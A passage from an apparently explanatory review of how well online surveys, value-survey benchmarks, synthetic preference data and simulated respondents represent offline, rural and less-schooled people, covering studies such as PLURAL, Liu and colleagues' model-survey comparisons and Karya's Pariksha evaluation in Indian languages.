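For urban and rural residence alone, the average score is 0.63. With only two groups, this means the urban share of the Global Dialogues sample differs from the benchmark by 37 percentage points. According to the 2018 UN figures that Hadfield uses as the benchmark, 55 per cent of the world's people live in urban areas. Since online surveys have too few rural respondents, the sample's urban share must be higher, at about 92 per cent, assuming the survey classed everyone as urban or rural.

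Hadfield also calculates that weighting an average round's 1,075 respondents jointly by country and urban or rural residence would leave only as much precision as about 96 unweighted respondents, mainly because so few are rural. Weighting jointly by country, sex and age would leave as much precision as 189.

Weighting explains only part of the drop to 189. The average design effect is 3.04, which by itself would leave about 354. Hadfield also multiplies by f, the share of respondents whose group appears in the population tables:

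effective sample size = n × f / design effect

His averages imply that f is only about 0.53, so nearly half the respondents fall outside the matched groups. He doesn't say who they are. Their recorded age or sex may not have fit the UN's categories, for instance because the survey used different age bands. That is likelier than missing population figures, because the UN tables cover 237 countries and areas.

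Unmatched respondents also lower the index. The index equals the sum of the smaller of p and q in each group, which is 10 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 70 per cent in the invented example. Unmatched respondents add nothing to this sum, so with f at 0.53, Global Dialogues could not have scored above 0.53 for country by sex by age, however well CIP recruited. Better matching of categories might raise both the score of 0.34 and the effective sample size of 189 without new interviews.

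The effective sample size is also flawed in the other direction, because it covers only groups with at least one respondent. People in groups with no respondents are left out of the calculation, so their absence doesn't lower the figure.

The World Values Survey scores lower on the index but is much more precise. Its waves average 57,600 people and score 0.20 for country by sex by age, but their effective sample size is 5,695. Hadfield attributes the low score to the countries each wave leaves out. Matching may also contribute, since his averages imply that well under half the respondents fall in matched groups. The survey finds respondents by visiting randomly chosen households, including those with no internet connection, but the index does not account for this.

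Hadfield's standard scorecard doesn't measure schooling, literacy or internet access. A sample of only graduates with broadband could get the maximum score of 1 if it had the right mix of countries, ages, sexes, religions and places of residence. Adding schooling would be easy wherever population figures exist, and it could change scores greatly. In the pandemic-era Facebook sample from Burkina Faso, the share of people who hadn't completed primary school was 69 percentage points lower than in the population, so the sample would score at most 0.31 on schooling alone.

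### UNDP's phone survey

UNDP's survey reached some of the people that the online projects missed. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the polling company GeoPoll questioned about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, including India, Nigeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Comoros. In 19 of the countries, interviewers phoned participants, so they did not need a smartphone or the ability to read. Participants in Germany and the United States answered online.

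UNDP calls the samples nationally representative, with quotas for age, gender and education but not for urban or rural residence. In Pakistan, however, a phone survey can fill its quota of women only with those who have a phone or can use someone else's. GeoPoll dialled random numbers in "some cases", but it's unclear how it found people in the others. The mix of survey modes also makes comparisons with Germany and the United States harder.

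The survey collected opinions about AI, which is much easier to do by phone than having people compare model answers. But it shows that an ordinary polling budget for each country is enough to survey people in places where PRISM had no participants.

### Attention checks that also test reading

People recruited for an online study can still be left out of its results. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) studied whether annotators prefer texts with words that chatbots overuse, such as "nuanced". They recruited 400 Prolific members from countries where English is official or widely used, because AI companies often hire annotators in poorer countries. Of these participants, 90 per cent were in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. They compared pairs of scientific summaries of about 100 words each.

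Two of the pairs were checks, with a sentence partway through the text telling participants that the item wasn't real and that they should click the left button. Juzek and Ward excluded 158 people, or 40 per cent, for failing these checks. Other exclusions brought the total to 47 per cent, which they say is in line with earlier research.

A hidden instruction catches cheats and people who click without reading. It may also catch an honest participant who reads the beginning of each summary, struggles with the academic English and chooses on a general impression. Juzek and Ward didn't measure reading ability, so nobody knows how many of the 158 were weak readers. Many would also have failed a separate check for answering too fast, which suggests that haste was a common cause, though some people may rush because a text is too difficult for them.

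If weak readers fail more often, the check changes who is in the sample. Suppose 20 per cent of annotators have little schooling, and 60 per cent of that group fail the check, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The group's share of the remaining sample then falls to 12 per cent. Weighting can restore it to 20 per cent, but only by giving more weight to the members who passed, who are its best readers.

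Other checks require less reading. A minimum response time flags people who rush without excluding slow readers. Community Alignment's attention tests offered one relevant answer and several absurd ones. For example, when the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, the absurd answers were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Anyone who understands the gist can pass, and an interviewer can read the test aloud.

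A project can find out whether its check tests reading by giving it in writing to a random half of participants and as a recording to the rest. If people with little schooling fail the written version much more often than the recorded one, and other people don't, the written check is excluding them because of their reading ability.

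## Testing language models against value surveys

Researchers also use value surveys to test finished models. If a model's answers resemble Americans' answers more than Egyptians', its training may have favoured an American outlook. How far that conclusion holds depends on how researchers get answers from the model and how survey teams got answers from people.

### From a survey question to a distance

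The researcher first removes survey questions that make no sense for a machine, such as how healthy it feels. She asks the model each remaining question with its answer options and calculates the share of its answers that goes to each option. For each country, she then measures how far these shares are from those of the country's respondents and averages the distances over all the questions.

Researchers get the model's shares in several ways. Some read the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text. Others ask the same question many times and count the answers. Liu and colleagues had models state percentages for the options directly. These methods can give different results, since a model that states 70 per cent for "agree" may choose "agree" every time it is asked to pick. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that the option probabilities often don't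 match the answer a model gives in text.

For the distance, Liu and colleagues use the normalised Wasserstein distance. It measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how many options along, to turn it into the other. With N options in order, and F(k) for the share of answers that fall on the first k options, it equals

distance = Σ |F_model(k) − F_people(k)| / (N − 1), summed over k = 1 to N − 1

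With two options the sum has one term, so the distance is the gap between the two shares. If a model agrees with a statement 70 per cent of the time and 58 per cent of people agree, the distance is |0.70 − 0.58| / 1 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The alignment score is 1 minus the distance, here 0.88. With four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", moving every answer by one option gives a distance of one third, and moving every answer from one end of the scale to the other gives a distance of 1.

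A model that gives a single answer counts as 100 per cent for that option. If a country splits evenly on a yes/no question, the model will be 50 points off from the country's answers whichever option it picks. Single answers therefore score lower than percentages, and the two kinds of score aren't comparable.

### Which people the models resemble

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) first applied the method worldwide, using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. It compared the probabilities that one Anthropic model assigned to the answer options with the share of people in each country who chose them, using a distance measure that ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States,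 Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The human feedback used to train it came mainly from North Americans.

The model also put nearly all its probability on one option where people disagreed. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. Naming a country in the question could overcorrect the model's answers. About 31 per cent of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of 1 per cent by default and 74 per cent when asked how a Russian would respond.

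Later studies with other models found a similar lean. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) placed five models closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Liu and colleagues compared eight models with respondents in 66 countries on 144 questions. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, and its answers were not especially close to those of Chinese respondents.

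These scores look less impressive when compared with a simple benchmark. Liu and colleagues averaged the answers of all the countries and scored that average against each country. For most countries, the average was closer to people's answers than DeepSeek-R1 was. Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the survey's last three waves, using 75 questions that all three included. Both models were closest to the newest wave, but this test covered only countries that the models already matched well.

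Training a model for a particular country doesn't necessarily bring it closer to that country's people. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) placed six models built for India and six global ones on the map that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. With the questions in English, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any of the Indian models was. On 94 other questions that divide Indians and Americans, none of the 11 models tested leaned significantly towards India. This second test excluded GPT-4o because the researchers couldn't get the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. Several Indian models are global models with added training on Indian text, which seems to teach the language more than the outlook. Most of the 12 models were small, and the strongest global one was GPT-4o, so the result may not hold for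 the best current models.

One of the 94 questions asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Fifty-three per cent of Indians and 17 per cent of Americans said it would be somewhat or very good. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent. The comparison has a flaw, though, because the score treats refusal as one more option, and 19 per cent of Indians refused to answer, compared with less than 1 per cent of Americans. A model that always answers will lose points against India for this reason alone.

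### Asking in another language

Durmus and colleagues asked questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and the answers did not move closest to those of each language's speakers. They should have if models learned people's values along with their language. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that the same model could express different values in different languages. But a difference between a model's English and Chinese answers needn't match the difference between English and Chinese speakers.

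Liu and colleagues got a more encouraging result with eight languages and ten countries. Using the survey's own translation improved the score in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons, but the gains were modest. Averaged over the eight models, asking in Chinese instead of English brought the answers 2.4 points closer to those of Chinese respondents, and asking in German brought them 2 points closer to those of German respondents.

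Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found almost no gain from questioning newer models in the survey respondents' language. They put 101 questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi. Using the respondents' language instead of English moved Gemini's answers 1.2 points closer to the respondents' answers and the other three models' answers 0.5 to 3.4 points further away. The models' answers changed by 11 to 14 points on average, but mostly not toward the respondents' answers.

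The two studies differ in too many ways to say for certain why they disagree. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues took a single answer to each question. Asking for percentages resembles asking a model to estimate what a population thinks, and the prompt's language then suggests which population. Consistent with this, three of the four models Wedgwood and colleagues tested came closest to people's answers when asked to predict how someone from the country would answer. Liu and colleagues also tested only countries where the World Values Survey had used one language, which excludes multilingual countries.

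Changing a survey's language always changes its wording too. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, tried to separate the two effects in a September study of JEV, a model that returns a probability for every option and never writes text. They used a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede and described the respondent as either Saudi or American. Changing the nationality moved the answers 87 per cent of the distance between Hofstede's published scores for the two countries in English and 62 per cent in Arabic, measured in the direction of that difference. These figures overstate the match, because the model reversed the order of the two countries on one of the six dimensions, long-term orientation.

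Asseri and Asseri then mixed English and Arabic within prompts. Translating the questions into Arabic reduced the movement by about 30 percentage points, whereas translating the rest of the prompt, including the description of the respondent, reduced it by only 4, which could be chance. In English, for example, the "Saudi" answers showed stronger agreement that nobody should ever break an organisation's rules, but in Arabic the answers for the two nationalities were alike. The study used only one Arabic translation, so its wording, rather than Arabic in general, could be the cause. When the prompt described no respondent, switching to Arabic did not make the answers more Saudi.

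An October study, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested five models on the Political Compass, using the official Spanish and French versions and machine translations of the English original. The Political Compass uses 62 political statements to place a respondent on an economic and a social axis, so it isn't a value survey. Each model's average answers to the statements correlated at about 0.95 between the official and machine versions in Spanish, and at 0.94 in French. Rewording the English statements gave a slightly lower correlation, 0.92, so machine translation changed the answers no more than paraphrasing did.

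Some results still differed between the official and machine translations. Mistral Large scored 1.7 units further left on the economic axis in the official Spanish version than in English. With the machine version, the gap was 1.2 units and was no longer clearly different from zero when the analysis resampled the statements. For Qwen-2.5, the economic gap between Spanish and French changed sign. These differences can occur despite a correlation of 0.95 because the correlation mainly reflects which statements a model accepts and which it rejects. If a translation made a model agree one step less with every statement, the correlation would still be 1. The economic score also depends on only 18 statements, so a few changed answers can shift it.

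Spanish and French are easy cases because translation systems and language models have been trained on large amounts of text in both, and both have an official questionnaire to compare with. Machine translation is much less reliable for languages with little digital text, as the round-trip tests showed. A model may also misinterpret a flawless translation. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, yet Agarwal and colleagues dropped prompts written entirely in Hindi from part of their study because most of the models followed Hindi instructions poorly.

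Matching answers can also be misleading if the questionnaire was in the model's training data. The model may recognise a well-known question from a few words and give its usual answer, even if the rest of the translation would confuse a person. A model's matching answers to two versions are therefore weak evidence that both would work in an interview.

*Clash of Languages* (November 2026) covered more languages. For each of 16 languages, it compared the position that models treat as politically neutral with the values of that language's speakers in the World Values Survey. It found no significant correlation on any of 11 topics, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. With 16 languages, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant even in a single test.

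### Errors on the human side

The score is the distance between a model's answers and people's answers, so an error in the human answers changes it as much as an error in the model's. In the invented country from the section on weighting, 70 per cent of online adults agree with a statement, compared with 58 per cent of all adults. Suppose model A agrees 70 per cent of the time and model B 58 per cent. The table gives their distances in percentage points for Case A, where schooling explains all of the difference between people online and offline.

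| Compared with | Share who agree | Model A (70%) | Model B (58%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online sample | 70% | 0 | 12 |
| All adults | 58% | 12 | 0 |
| Adults with secondary schooling | 80% | 10 | 22 |
| Adults with less schooling | 40% | 30 | 18 |

Model A matches the online sample exactly and model B is 12 points off, but model B is closer to the population. A developer who trains a model on online annotators' choices and then tests it against an online survey will tend to see a close match like model A's, because the same people are missing from both the annotators and the survey sample.

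DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Egypt differ by 11 points. If a benchmark were off by 12 points on most of its questions, the error could be as large as the difference between a country the model matches well and one it matches badly.

The World Values Survey and Pew's surveys are much better than an online panel, but they also have errors. Household surveys can miss people with little schooling, as Afrobarometer did in Nigeria. Interviewers also affect the answers. In Benin, rural women expressed far more support for gender equality to an interviewer than when they answered privately on a tablet. A model that gives egalitarian answers would seem closer to those women if the benchmark came from the interviews. Pew's international surveys mix home visits, phone calls and online questionnaires, so the size of this error probably varies by country.

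The choice of survey languages also limits these comparisons. Researchers can't compare a model's answers in a language with those of its speakers if the survey wasn't offered in that language. When a survey is offered in several languages, each version attracts different people. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a model's answers to English prompts about Kenya with the answers of Kenyans who took the survey in English. Those respondents are likely to have more schooling than Kenyans in general, many of whom would rather answer in Swahili.

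The benchmark's answers may also be up to nine years older than a model from 2026, because survey teams collected the latest wave of the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022, partly during the pandemic. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, add that models have probably been trained on both the survey's questions and its published results. A model that states accurate percentages for Egypt may therefore be reproducing a published table. This is useful for forecasting Egyptians' answers but doesn't show that the model's advice would suit them.

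Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put 47 questions in English to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and scored how closely each model's answers matched each respondent's. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated people and of Western Europeans. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in scores as 15 personal traits combined, including education, income and religion. Country and traits together explained considerably more than either did alone.

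This doesn't show up in national averages. In the table, model B matches the country's average exactly but is about 20 points away from both of the country's educational groups. The surveys usually record schooling, so researchers could report a separate distance for each level without more interviews.

Comparing a model with individual respondents favors moderate answers, because a middle option is never far from anyone's choice. If people spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle one scores 0.76 on Wightman and colleagues' measure, while one that always picks an end scores 0.60. The ten models they tested scored between 0.58 and 0.75. A higher-scoring model may therefore just give more moderate answers.

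### Do forced choices reveal anything?

Some researchers doubt that we can learn much about a model from its answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models answered the Political Compass differently when the prompt didn't force them to choose an option. The answers also changed with the method of forcing, with paraphrasing, and when models could reply in open-ended text. Users rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so the open-ended replies matter more.

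In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured the instability of survey answers from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another test, GPT-4o was asked whether it preferred saving lives in one country or another. It appeared to value some nationalities more than others when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time that option was available.

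People's answers also depend on the format, as they did in Benin, and the survey respondents in this comparison all saw the same fixed format. But models are unstable in different ways from people. *Probable but Not Valid* cites a study in which models reacted to wording changes that don't affect people and didn't show typical human biases such as acquiescence.

One remedy is to average over many formats. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) built a benchmark from the World Values Survey that words each question in several ways, though she tested it on PaLM, an old Google model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) recommends drawing dozens of answers per question and reporting several distance measures, because two common ones correlate only weakly.

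Averages over many questions are also steadier than single answers. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, each model's country scores correlated with its original ones at 0.97 or more. This is consistent with Khan and colleagues' findings, because shifts on single questions can largely cancel out over 144 of them. A finding about which countries a model is closest to can therefore be fairly reliable even if the model's answer on a single topic, such as divorce, is not.

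Changing how a model is tested tends to affect the size of a result more than its direction. Asseri and Asseri repeated their study with eight ways of phrasing the request. The Saudi–American difference had the same direction every time, but in Arabic it ranged from 42 to 72 per cent of the published size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models' overall political lean stays the same across questionnaires. Finer comparisons are less reliable. In the October translation study, switching from English to Spanish or French reversed four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models, though some of those models were nearly tied.

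Newer models seem more consistent, at least when questions are reworded. In the same study, answers to the original and paraphrased English statements correlated at 0.81 for GPT-3.5 and 0.95 for GPT-5.2. Answers still vary somewhat when a question is repeated word for word. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer every time to 73 per cent of the questions it answered, compared with 54 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 15 per cent for DeepSeek V4. Opus 4.7 also refused, or gave no usable answer, in 21 per cent of attempts. The main comparison left out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions, so the scores provide little evidence on those subjects.

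Even stable survey answers may not predict well what a model writes for its users. Some evidence from free text is consistent with the survey results. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested showed a similar lean in their replies to everyday prompts. Agarwal and colleagues had 115 Indians from Prolific write short texts about subjects such as their favourite festival, most of them with a model's suggestions. Suggestions from both GPT-4o and Sarvam-M made the writing more Western or more exotic. Both results concern general tendencies, so they don't show that a model's answer to a particular survey question predicts its advice on the same subject.

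Researchers can test that by asking a model many times, in varied wordings, whether a married daughter should take in her widowed mother, and separately asking it for advice as the daughter would. Suppose it agrees in 70 per cent of the survey runs, the same share as in the online sample, but recommends taking in the mother in only 20 per cent of the advice runs. The advice that users read would then differ from the online sample by 50 percentage points.

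## Survey-based synthetic data and simulated respondents

Survey interviewers have already visited many of the people whom AI feedback projects miss. A developer could use a language model to turn these people's answers into preference data instead of recruiting more annotators online. A woman with no phone would then have some influence on a model without reading a chatbot's answers. A bolder proposal is to skip the interview and use a model to predict what she would have said.

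### From a survey answer to a preference

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. It starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the latest wave of the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Most of the interviews were face to face, so 100 respondents picked at random in a country where 60 per cent of adults are offline should include about 60 offline people.

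The survey has 59 groups of related questions. The researchers kept 41 about what people should do or aim for, such as whether family should come before leisure. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about habits, such as how often someone attends religious services. They then drew 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

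Suppose one of the Zimbabweans is Rudo, a 63-year-old widow who left school after primary school. An interviewer asks her in Shona whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, and she says "agree". Her answer then goes through two steps.

1. A language model receives Rudo's personal details, the group of questions and her answers. It writes five scenarios in English, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. In one, Rudo asks whether to move in with her married daughter, whose husband objects. The preferred answer is that her daughter owes her a home, and the rejected one is that the couple's privacy comes first.
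2. The model expands both answers into full-length replies like a chatbot's, keeping the position of each.

A triplet is a prompt and its two replies. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 triplets, though multiplying 41 groups by 2,000 people by five triplets gives 410,000.

Rudo never chose between the two replies. She may believe in a daughter's duty and still prefer the advice that keeps the peace with her son-in-law. The instructions also told the model to take sides, so a hesitant "agree" probably produces as firm a reply as "strongly agree". The researchers read 50 triplets and found that 49 fitted the person's survey answers. That is good evidence that the model followed the survey, but only the respondents could confirm that they would have picked the replies labelled as preferred.

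Each person supplies about 200 triplets, so the 20,000 or so from a country reflect only 100 people. With a sample that small, chance can shift the estimated share of people holding a view by nearly 10 percentage points in either direction. Putting more of the 156,658 respondents through the same steps would reduce this error, but it wouldn't remove errors in the survey itself, such as mistranslated questions.

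### What training on PLURAL changed

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether differences between countries survived the conversion by training a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89 per cent of the time with the original survey answers and 78 per cent with the synthetic preferences, compared with 20 per cent for blind guessing. Much of the difference clearly survived, but the model that wrote the scenarios had each person's details as well as their answers, so national stereotypes could also have made the countries easy to tell apart.

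The next test used GLOBE, a study that scored countries on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness, by surveying more than 17,300 middle managers. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of the five countries and gave each copy 900 dilemmas. GPT-5 Mini then rated the answers on seven-point scales. Training reduced the average distance between these ratings and the country's GLOBE scores by 15.7 per cent for Japan to 27.7 per cent for India. Telling the original model where the user came from reduced it by 6.3 per cent at most.

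The survey answers seem to have contributed to the fall in error. When the researchers generated 5,000 Indian triplets from invented personas instead of survey respondents, the error fell by 7 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for 5,000 triplets from PLURAL. A stricter control would keep the same respondents but swap their answers at random.

GLOBE is usefully independent of the survey PLURAL used. But it surveyed middle managers, who are not the people PLURAL adds, so a model could move closer to the values of Zimbabwe's managers and further from Rudo's.

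Most of the improvement may also have little to do with any particular country. India's error fell from 1.30 to 0.94 points, still almost twice the average difference between two countries' GLOBE profiles (0.49). The five trained models differed by only 0.09 points on average, or 18 per cent of the real spread. If the Indian model is about that close to the others, a model trained on another country would be at most 1.03 points from India's profile, a reduction in error of at least 21 per cent without any Indian data. Training on replies that take sides may change how a model handles dilemmas in general. Training the model to imitate the preferred replies, instead of contrasting them with the rejected ones, preserved up to 30 per cent of the spread.

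Finally, 176 people compared replies from two models and said which reply was more typical of values in their country. The table shows who these people were and the estimated chance that they chose the reply from the model trained on PLURAL.

| | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen over the original model | 72% | 58% | 71% |
| Chosen over a model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | – |
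| Number of judges | 68 | 75 | 33 |
| Women | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| Under 30 | 52 | 41 | 3 |
| Aged 60 or over | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The Brazilian results could be due to chance, but the Indian and Japanese ones are clear. However, the judges saw only the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker for everyday requests.

The judges came from Prolific, which had too few members in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the test there. The data came from household interviews, but the human check depended on the kind of panel that PLURAL was meant to get beyond. Asking the judges what is typical of a country doesn't solve this, because a 25-year-old man in Mumbai may have only a rough idea of what older village women think. The judges also said which reply fitted their own values. Those answers are closer to ordinary preference data, but the researchers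 didn't report them.

All the triplets are in English. This stops differences between languages from looking like differences in values, but it doesn't show what the trained model would advise in Shona. Language can greatly change a model's answer to a single question. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B answer as Jordanians choosing between freedom and security. It put all its probability on freedom in English but 79 per cent on security in Arabic, much closer to the 90 per cent of Jordanians who chose security.

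### Better scores, less variety

The small differences between the PLURAL models are part of a wider problem with cultural tuning, which is further training on material about particular cultures. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then had the models answer 31 questions as other respondents from those countries, based on details such as the respondents' sex, class and education. Training brought every model's answers closer to people's, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

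Training also made the models' answers much more alike. The researchers measured how far answers differed, on average, between people from different countries, with 0 meaning that everyone answers identically. Real respondents scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. Real respondents used an average of 3.6 answer options per question, and the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7. Nearly all the trained models always chose "do not trust very much" when asked about people of another nationality, although 54 per cent of real respondents trusted such people somewhat.

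Both results can come from how the match is scored. Suppose 60 per cent of people agree with a statement and nothing in their profiles reveals which ones. A model that always agrees matches 60 per cent of them, while one that agrees at random 60 per cent of the time matches only 52 per cent (0.6² + 0.4²), even though it reproduces the public's split. Scoring one person at a time therefore rewards a model for dropping the minority view.

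This is a serious fault in a simulated survey, which is meant to measure how opinion is split. An assistant doesn't need to give conflicting advice in the same proportions as the public, but it does need to respond to differences between its users, and training made it less responsive to them. The loss may be greatest for people whose views are unusual for their country. For one Nigerian profile, the match got worse in every model family, in one case falling from 51.5 to 37.6, though a single profile can't show how common this is.

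### Simulating people nobody interviewed

A bolder proposal, called silicon sampling, is to give a model a description of a person, ask it a survey question, and repeat this for thousands of descriptions. The method is appealing because a simulated survey takes minutes, costs little, and can cover countries where no survey panel operates.

Some results are encouraging. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested four models' estimates of what people in 125 countries believe about others' willingness to pay towards climate action. The estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average, which made them roughly as accurate as those from a conventional statistical model. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) found that simulated Chilean respondents' answers to questions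 about trust were more than 90 per cent accurate, though accuracy varied widely between questions.

High accuracy can be easy to achieve when most people give the same answer, so a simulation should be compared with a simple baseline. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) made this comparison in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, using World Values Survey data from 63 countries. Their baseline was the most common answer among real people of the same country, age, sex, education and type of settlement, or among a broader group where necessary. It was right 39 per cent of the time. Four models given the same details, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were right 17 to 25 per cent of the time. The models did much better at estimating the overall distribution of answers, especially when asked for percentages.

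Jian and colleagues tested nine open models on 59 countries and found that most of them simulated people more accurately in richer countries and in those with more internet use. More than 95 per cent of Iraqis and about 60 per cent of Americans said they trust their family completely, but one model put both figures at around 40 per cent. Powdthavee and Geiger also found larger errors in poorer and less connected countries.

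Giving the models the same group's real answers to three related questions usually improved accuracy and narrowed the gaps between countries. But getting those answers requires surveying the group, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Preference tuning generally didn't improve accuracy or narrow the gaps.

### Schooling, rural life and internet access

Models that simulate survey respondents may rely mostly on the country's name. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated European Social Survey respondents in 30 countries with two small models. When profiles included only age and sex, the simulated national averages were unrelated to the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation to 0.52. Adding schooling, work and income then lowered it slightly, and neither adding settlement type nor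 adding internet use together with union membership helped consistently. Averaging the neighbouring countries' real answers predicted national averages with about a third of the model's error.

Within countries, the typical correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.03, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary regression on five personal traits. This was partly because most prompts gave the answer scale only as numbers, which led the model to read some scales backwards. Naming the ends of the scale raised the within-country correlation to 0.08 on the questions tested. Larger models may do better, but Europe should be an easy case because researchers have surveyed it thoroughly.

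When models do use schooling, they can exaggerate its effect. Chen and colleagues compared real and simulated answers about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for everyone. Real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's differed by 74. Some of that gap may be chance, because it comes from about 90 simulated people divided into several groups. Still, exaggerating how different unschooled people are could do as much harm as ignoring them. The profiles also included urban or rural residence, but the comparison of group differences did not.

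GeoPoll, the company that ran UNDP's phone survey, interviewed more than 1,000 Kenyans by phone and used models to simulate respondents with the same age, sex, schooling, location and urban or rural residence. GeoPoll reports that the models were wrong about major facts such as unemployment and the use of digital platforms. They also overestimated internet access through laptops, which would be a natural mistake for a model trained mostly on data from richer countries. GeoPoll sells surveys, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and its summaries include no error figures for rural or less-schooled people.

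No study yet seems to have directly compared how accurate simulations are for online and offline people in the same poor country. Researchers could do this with existing World Values Survey data by scoring the simulated answers separately for each group and comparing both scores with those of a simple lookup.

### Why simulations still need interviews

Without such checks, a simulation can appear to confirm an online survey's mistake. In the invented country used earlier, an online survey finds 70 per cent agreement when the true figure is 58. Suppose a model trained mainly on text by people online estimates agreement among offline adults, who are 60 per cent of the population, at 65 per cent, when it is actually 50. The simulated national figure is then 67 per cent, close to the online survey's.

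This risk is greatest where there are few interviews for comparison. *Synthetic social data* (2025) notes that rural and low-income people may be underrepresented in the text that models learn from. According to *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026), surveys and official records also measure poor, rural and less literate people least well. An average error of 5 points across 125 countries is therefore weak evidence of accuracy for groups that survey teams rarely reach.

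An analyst can correct a simulation by interviewing a small random sample, simulating the same people, and subtracting the average error from the simulated result for the whole population. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which used American data, found that this calibration can produce unbiased population estimates even though individual answers remain hard to predict.

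How much the simulation adds depends on r, the correlation between simulated and real answers. With unlimited simulated people and the best possible weighting, n interviews become as precise as

n / (1 − r²)

interviews. At the correlation of 0.08 that Wang's model reached within countries, 200 interviews would be worth about 201. Even at 0.21, they would be worth only 209. Making them worth 400 would take a correlation of about 0.7. A project that pays for the interviews it needs to check a simulation may therefore get nearly all its information from the interviews.

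## Field projects that collect judgements by voice or through local organisations

Even with simulation, researchers still need to ask people, so several projects, most of them in India, are looking for cheaper ways to reach those whom online panels miss. Some recruit paid workers through local organisations, and others interview people with automated phone calls.

### Pariksha

Karya is an Indian organisation that offers paid digital work to people in rural and low-income communities through a smartphone app. By January 2026 it had signed up 134,565 workers in 28 states, 58 per cent of them women, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025).

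In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), Karya's workers judged 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers first wrote 20 prompts in each language. Five were about health, five about money and ten about local culture, such as why, in Telugu tradition, a woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child. The models answered in at most 300 words. On a smartphone, a worker saw a prompt with two unlabelled answers, chose one or called it a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. In a separate task, workers scored single answers for language, quality and invented facts. Three workers judged each of about 30,000 items, giving about 90,000 judgements, and GPT-4 judged the same items.

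The workers agreed with one another moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for the paired comparisons (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). If the three possible verdicts were equally common, two workers would have agreed about 69 per cent of the time. Kappa between the workers and GPT-4 was 0.55 on health and money but 0.44 on culture. When workers found invented facts in both answers, they still picked a winner in 53 per cent of cases, whereas GPT-4 did so in 87 per cent.

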